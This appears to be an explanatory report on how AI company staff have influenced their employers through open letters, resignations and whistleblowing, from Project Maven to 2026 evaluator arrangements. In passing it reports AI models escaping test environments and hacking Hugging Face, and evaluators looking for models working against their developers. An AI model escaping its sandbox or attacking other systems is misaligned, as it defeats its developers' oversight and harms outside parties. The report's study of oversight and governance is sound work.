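In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software with little publicity, and early in 2018 its employees began arguing about it on internal message boards. Nine engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win classified contracts. Others sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". It asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 3,100 people had signed the letter by early April, and the number later passed 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned.

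Managers at first defended the contract. They said the software only flagged images for people to review, its uses were non-offensive, and it could save lives. They also told staff it was worth just $9 million, although internal emails that reporters later obtained showed that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, announced that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles in which he ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, so the staff had won their first demand and part of their second.

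The principles also affected work that the protesters had not mentioned. That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with its principles. Google left Project Maven, as the protesters had wanted, but the Pentagon continued to use AI to analyse drone footage under the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

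In February 2025 Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to protect national security. The pledge had lasted almost seven years, but because it was a company policy, managers could rewrite it without asking the people who had fought for it.

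Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company said those it fired had disrupted its offices, which the 2018 letter had not done, so the two cases are not strictly comparable.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial company. The directors had a duty to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

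By Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had promised all of them jobs. They demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. About 500 signed at first, and the number soon passed 700. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although he was one of the four directors who had removed Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of those four.

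The employees had some good reasons to object. The board had hardly explained its decision and had named two interim chief executives in three days. According to the letter, the directors had also told managers that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But the employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign and that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft.

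Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and misinformed it about safety procedures. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board found that trust had broken down, but that worries about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal and his conduct had not made it necessary.

Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, but the staff's threat to leave gave the directors very little reason to hold out. If nearly everyone had gone to Microsoft, the work would have continued at a company where the nonprofit had no say. Unlike Google's pledge, the result lasted, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 and still runs OpenAI.

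In this case collective pressure defeated an attempt at oversight. The directors had more formal power than anyone else in these four cases, but they could use it only if the employees would work for whomever they appointed.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which could cut it off from military contractors. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing the uses Anthropic had refused. They thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in.

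The number of people who signed the open letter rose quickly. The Decoder counted 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, while Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* puts the later total at almost a thousand. About half of the early signatories withheld their names from the public list. The organisers did not work for any AI company.

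More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits. They asked for much less than the Maven protesters, who had opposed all warfare technology.

The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that they had no interest in it or in weapons that operated without human involvement. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, and feared its restrictions might interfere in an emergency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable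 to control weapons by themselves.

Managers seemed to agree with much of the letter. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. According to Engadget, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines. He also criticised the Pentagon for threatening to use the Defense Production Act, the law that Biden's reporting rules had relied on.

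That day Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours Altman announced an agreement to supply OpenAI's models for the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement contained both limits. Critics noticed that it allowed all lawful uses and relied heavily on existing law to rule out other uses. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", according to Fortune (2026). Apparently referring to Anthropic, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked whoever was in power. A few days later OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

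In April, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, but that same week the company reportedly signed an agreement allowing its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly stated that the models were not intended for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

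Anthropic went to court, and a group of Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The signatories hoped the companies would hold out together, but both of their employers made deals within about two months. The signatories may have helped get the extra wording into OpenAI's agreement, although customers were also complaining. Anthropic had taken its position before any of them signed.

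### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A week later, employees of several frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to create the tools and institutions needed to deliberately slow this process.

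The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted to have the option. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's public list, lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Two signatories had previously written AI policy in the White House. Ben Buchanan had advised Biden and now consulted for Anthropic, while Dean Ball had helped draft Trump's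 action plan and now worked for OpenAI.

Both companies endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, was glad the statement existed but thought it played down the danger. He objected to the phrase "may need the option to buy time", and would have preferred the signatories to talk about stopping before automated research got out of control. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that this would have been more accurate, but thought that the word "stop" would have lost the organisers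 many signatures. Google's staff were able to make a blunter demand in 2018 partly because they needed only their own colleagues to sign, whereas the organisers of the 2026 statement wanted senior people from rival companies.

### The American government's response

At first the government seemed open to the idea. Semafor reported that Trump floated further controls on AI development after the Hugging Face incident and the statement. On 4 August the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer announced his support in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for mandatory rules.

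By September the administration was arguing against a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, while Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already opposed the idea. The next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, also opposed a moratorium and wanted companies to take the lead on safety.

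On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On 3 December the heads of Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. One was to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

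External audits may turn out to be useful, but the signatories had asked the government to help build a way for companies and countries to slow down together. The accord instead leaves American companies to police themselves. It is also hard to credit the staff with the accord, since it followed a long series of security incidents that would have put pressure on the White House anyway.

Two commenters on thezvi's post had disagreed about whether the statement would work. One thought open letters from employees succeed when they pressure management, as at OpenAI in 2023, and expected this one to fail because it was aimed at the government. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such letters are very useful to them because they know they can't judge the subject themselves, and a public warning from credible people helps them justify acting. Gottheimer's announcement is a small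 example of this, but so far events fit the first commenter's prediction better.

### Staff pressure or management preference

When a chief executive signs his own employees' petition, it is hard to tell whether the staff are influencing him or he is influencing them. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement appeared. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

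The share of anonymous signatories gives some indication of how risky people thought it was to sign. Just under a quarter of the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous at launch, compared with about half in the early days of "We Will Not Be Divided". Employees probably felt safer putting their names to something their bosses supported. Nearly half of the names at launch came from Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed.

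This does not show that the employees were insincere or that managers told them to sign. Some wanted more than their employers had promised. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people had to slow the race "to survive". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved. Staff may also have influenced their managers for years before the statement, in conversations that left no public record.

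The companies had their own reason to like the request, because it did not require any of them to give anything up alone. In an invented example, two rival companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A chief executive in this position can keep racing while sincerely wanting a government to slow everyone down.

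A company can also support a slowdown in principle but oppose particular rules. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other companies. The company endorsed its staff's request to Washington, but staff had apparently been unable to get its attention for a problem in its own systems.

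The clearest evidence of staff influence comes from cases where management reversed its position. Google defended the Maven contract for weeks and then decided not to renew it, and OpenAI's directors reinstated Sam Altman days after dismissing him. The two companies that endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" had to change their positions little, if at all, so their endorsements are weaker evidence of staff influence.

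### Being hard to replace

The four groups also differed in what they threatened to do:

| Case | Share of staff who signed | Threat to leave | Management's position | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | About 5% at Google | A few people resigned | Opposed, then gave way | The weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI's board | More than 90% | Nearly everyone | Executives backed the staff against the board | Yes |
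| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Under 1% at Google | None in the letter | Sympathetic, but made deals | Neither company held out |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | About 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, 2% at Google DeepMind | None | Two companies endorsed it | The government has not granted the request |

The percentages in the last row are rough. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, calculated them by dividing the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

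In the game between the engineer and her company, her objection worked only if the company would rather restore the safety check than lose her. The same is true of a group, but the company's loss isn't proportional to the number who leave. Suppose ten engineers can run a training system, and the company can lose three without much trouble because the others will cover their work. It loses 2 for each further departure, and would lose 6 by giving in to the engineers' demand. If six leave, the company loses only 6 and has no reason to give in. If seven leave, it loses 8, so it should give in. The seventh engineer's departure therefore changes the company's best choice, although it would have had no effect if she had left alone.

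Now suppose the company can quickly hire replacements, so that it loses only 0.5 for each departure after the third. Even if all ten leave, it loses just 3.5 and can ignore them, so a large number of signatures doesn't make up for staff being easy to replace.

This fits what happened at OpenAI. Few people could do the employees' work, almost all of them signed, and Microsoft's promise of jobs meant they could afford to leave. Each could also see how many others had signed, which reduced the danger of resigning alone. Google's staff had a weaker threat in 2018, since thousands of people were unlikely to quit over one contract. But Google was competing for scarce AI researchers, and the contract was still small, so giving in would lose it little revenue. The military agreements of 2026 were harder for a company to refuse, because officials had just shown with Anthropic how a refusal might hurt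 a company.

Employees could in theory also solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose enough people at both companies would leave if their employer raced, and that losing them would reduce its payoff by 2. A company that raced would then get 2 if its rival slowed down and −1 if its rival raced too. A company that slowed down would get 3 or 0 respectively, so slowing down would be better in both cases. However, the threat to leave would have to be credible at every leading company. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the companies whose staff had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and American employees have no such leverage over laboratories in China.

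thezvi also predicts that AI employees "will likely lose their leverage over time" and urges them to organise now, but offers no evidence. Automation is one possible reason. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and if models can take over the work of people who leave, a threat to resign will matter less. For a while the opposite could happen, since a company that relies on a few people to direct and check a great many AI agents may find those few even harder to replace.

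## Resignations and public warnings by AI company staff

A few AI company employees have quit and publicly explained why. This usually means giving up more than signing a petition does, because signers can keep their jobs. The best-known cases come from OpenAI in 2024 and from Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

### OpenAI in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, resigned in the same week in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team. Within two weeks Leike was doing similar research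 at Anthropic.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI in April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. On 17 May the news site Vox reported the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, but Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would let them keep their shares and release them from the promise.

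This change in company conduct is the easiest to trace of those that followed the departures, because the complaint concerned a single contract and OpenAI changed it. But Kokotajlo's refusal had achieved nothing on its own, and OpenAI acted only after reporters obtained the documents.

In June Kokotajlo and 12 other people published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but governments did not yet regulate many of the dangers that worried them. They asked companies to drop agreements that barred criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after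 other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives", and said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

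Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought OpenAI's staff did not fully understand what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he said, but kept racing because they believed no rival would act as responsibly if it won. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was too weak for the pressure it faced, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

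Two senior colleagues publicly supported much of what he said while staying in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

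Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). AI researchers had expressed similar fears for years. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Coxon's case was new because named staff at Anthropic, the company that most advertised its caution, agreed with a colleague who had just resigned.

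The timing also helped. Models from both companies had broken out of test environments that summer. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had voiced concerns two days before Coxon did. Talk of superhuman systems became harder to dismiss when OpenAI announced, on the day of the resignation, that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

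Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which critics could point out. He had seen more of OpenAI, the company he criticised for not understanding the stakes. He also gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before an expected stock market listing that might have valued the company at nearly $2 trillion. This is good evidence of his sincerity but has little bearing on whether he was right. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

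Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment. Executives at both companies had been arguing that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more capable models usually seem to follow their users' intentions better. But Nolan notes that when a more powerful model goes wrong, the consequences can be worse.

### What Congress did

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, an idea that Representative Ted Lieu had also raised privately with Democratic leaders. The anonymous critic of Coxon also liked this idea, because it would mean other lawmakers' staff did not have to learn about AI.

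It is harder to attribute any bill to Coxon. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced her bill on advanced models before he resigned. Lieu already had a bill with a Republican colleague to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. The day after the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it later that month, but it has not become law. The quick announcement suggests they were already working on the bill, though the publicity may have affected when they introduced it.

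The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives Coxon much more credit, saying his post led Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar to agree to sponsor a single bill on safety testing. This is hard to reconcile with Solender's report from the day before, in which congressional leaders showed little urgency and lawmakers had only "concepts of a plan". The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

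The resignation therefore drew a lot of attention, may have had a small effect on the timing of bills, and has so far not changed federal law. Kingdon's theory would explain the lack of change in federal law by the lack of an agreed solution. Coxon raised a problem with people who were already promoting a kill switch, a select committee and a total ban, and his posts did not help them choose among these.

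### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Four days after the resignation, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic on a continuing basis, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study models during training as well as after it. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) adds that they would have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

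Six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received desks and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company gave up any right to veto the METR staff's reports but kept a right to demand narrow redactions.

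Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the review entirely. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. Under the new terms, METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions and describe how far these depended on the redacted material.

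When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied in a letter of 4 December that the missing information could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Another OpenAI safety employee, David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, had quit by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job had been to describe OpenAI's safety work publicly, so he was better placed than most to know how accurate the reports were.

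OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will do at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers |
| METR | Examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitoring |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests |
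| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The pilot gives less access than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the company was retreating from its September pledge. Apollo Research, for example, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents this right to explain the limits on what it can publish as an essential part of the deal.

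An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In its announcement of the partnership, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

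### Whether the warnings led to the access

Amodei's promise came in the middle of a storm over Coxon's resignation, and a company preparing to sell shares had good reason to respond quickly. But Amodei gives two other reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. White's letter also attributes his proposal to the speed of progress. A chief executive has little to gain from crediting an employee who has just quit in protest, so these explanations don't rule out Coxon's influence. The dates are more useful:

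| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February and March | METR assesses internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| 28 July | METR describes the access that outside investigators would need after such incidents |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise employee-like access |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord, which includes outside evaluators |
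| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its four assessors |

The companies had started to give outside evaluators access before anyone resigned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators could use the four companies' best internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Apollo Research argued for going further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), explaining that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it probably began before Coxon's resignation too.

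Four days is also very little time to plan such a scheme from scratch. Coxon may have brought the announcement forward by days or weeks, or made its wording bolder, but he was probably not the reason Anthropic wanted evaluators. Any effect on OpenAI would be even less direct, since Altman was responding to Amodei. OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House accord. Robinson's departure evidently did not make the company keep Altman's stronger promise.

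Drafts of Amodei's essay from before 8 September and METR's August correspondence with Anthropic would help greatly in establishing whether Coxon influenced the promise of permanent access. If the promise was already in them, he would have made almost no difference to it. If it first appeared on 9 or 10 September, he would deserve much more credit than the public record supports.

### The dispute over leaving

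In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged people who care about safety to quit the leading companies. The essay started a public dispute over what had been a private choice. Opponents of leaving argue that it removes the people most likely to object from the places where their objections matter. Hirschman had the same worry about exit, and Lipsky had it about conscientious officials.

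Those who favour leaving can argue that safety staff make a company look more careful than it is and help it attract recruits and customers. People who depend on a company for salary and shares may also find reasons to believe that it is doing its best. Staff who stay also contribute their skills to a race they think is reckless, whatever they say about it. This last argument is stronger for someone like Coxon, whose work made models more capable, than for Hubinger, whose job is to make them safer.

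Those who stay believe the risk depends on how companies build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes this case and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If they are right, a careful person who quits leaves decisions to someone less careful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the companies should be making these decisions at all. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he would rather have regulation than trust Amodei's intentions.

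Past departures support both sides of the debate over whether to leave. After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI had no team devoted to the problem they had worked on, as opponents of leaving would predict. But by Leike's account, the company had been giving the team too few resources while he was still there. Anthropic's founders had quit OpenAI, and the company they created spends heavily on safety research. It is also one more competitor and, by Coxon's account, is now caught in the same race.

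Resigning and speaking up from inside can also reinforce each other. Coxon's warning was probably more persuasive because Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of it from inside, and they might not have spoken so bluntly that week if he had stayed. If everyone who agreed with him had left, nobody inside could have confirmed the next person's warning.

An invented example shows how the choice between staying and resigning depends on timing and on who the replacement would be. Suppose a safety researcher who stays has a 5% chance each year of changing an important decision, and the person who would replace her has a 3% chance. Over three years, staying raises the chance of a change by about six percentage points. If her public resignation has a 4% chance of changing an equally important decision, she should stay. But if the decisions that matter will all be made within a year, staying adds only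 two points and she should resign. If her replacement would be just as willing to object, staying adds nothing.

Nobody knows these numbers, but researchers could estimate some of them. They could count how often safety staff object to a launch and how often managers change their plans as a result. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this, if companies let them publish the results. To measure the effect of a departure, researchers would need people who left for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a family move or the vesting of their shares. If launch decisions became less cautious after those people left, that would support staying. If nothing changed, those people had probably made little difference, and little would be lost by following Bengio's advice.

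Researchers should also study the average effect of public resignations, including those that attracted no attention. Many people have left AI companies with warnings since 2023, and very few reached 100 million readers. The effect may also weaken over time, as the public learns less from each new resignation.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no rule

Employees who stay may still want to warn people outside the company about risks, but American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts. In 2024 some OpenAI employees got around this limit by complaining to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the contracts that discouraged them from speaking, since those contracts might have been illegal even if the risks they wanted to discuss were not.

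Three sets of rules try to deal with the problem more directly:

| Rules | Who can use them | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
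| EU whistleblower rules (cover the AI Act since August 2026) | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in limited cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in Congress) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The company, federal agencies or Congress |

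SB 53 covers warnings about catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken, as the *Right to Warn* signatories had wanted. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that one incident involving a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with biological or similar weapons, commits a serious crime or cyberattack largely on its own, or escapes its developer's control. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response.

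SB 53 would have given Coxon little protection. He worked on pretraining, so he may not have been among the staff it covers. He complained of an industry-wide race, which is hard to present as a specific danger from one company's activities. He also made his complaint publicly, and the law protects only reports to the officials and colleagues it lists. It does not list outside evaluators, so an engineer who reports a concern to someone at METR or Apollo may have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general.

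In Europe, a report must concern a breach of the law to be protected, but the AI Act widens what counts as a breach. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that knowingly ignores one may be breaking the law even if no rule mentions that danger. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025. People can also go public and keep their protection if, for instance, they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much these rules help an engineer in San Francisco, who can report to the AI Office but would probably have to fight a dismissal under American law.

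Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would let employees who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay, and would stop companies from making them sign these rights away. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

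Anthropic has proposed a different way for warnings to reach the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which registered evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. This duty would be stronger than a right to report, though the companies could still pay the evaluators. The draft would also override some state laws. If these included the whistleblower section of SB 53, Californian staff would depend on whatever Congress put in its place. Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) reports that the company was on the defensive after the draft leaked.

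Legal protection alone may not change much. In Dyck's study of corporate fraud, rewards seemed to matter more, and none of the three sets of rules offers a reward.

### Whether staff trust the channels

There seems to be no large public survey of whether staff at frontier AI companies know how to report a danger, or trust the people who would receive the report. Olson's survey covered software practitioners in general, few of whom are likely to have worked on frontier models. Almost half of the *Right to Warn* signatories hid their names, which suggests they feared retaliation for speaking publicly, though they might have felt differently about reporting confidentially to the board.

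Staff also need to believe that someone will act, and the reported dismissal of internal warnings at OpenAI gives them reason to doubt it.

SB 53 requires large developers to give their directors regular summaries of what staff have reported, and from 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymous totals of the reports that reach the state. A low total could mean that staff had little to report or that they did not trust the process, and the only way to find out would be to ask them.
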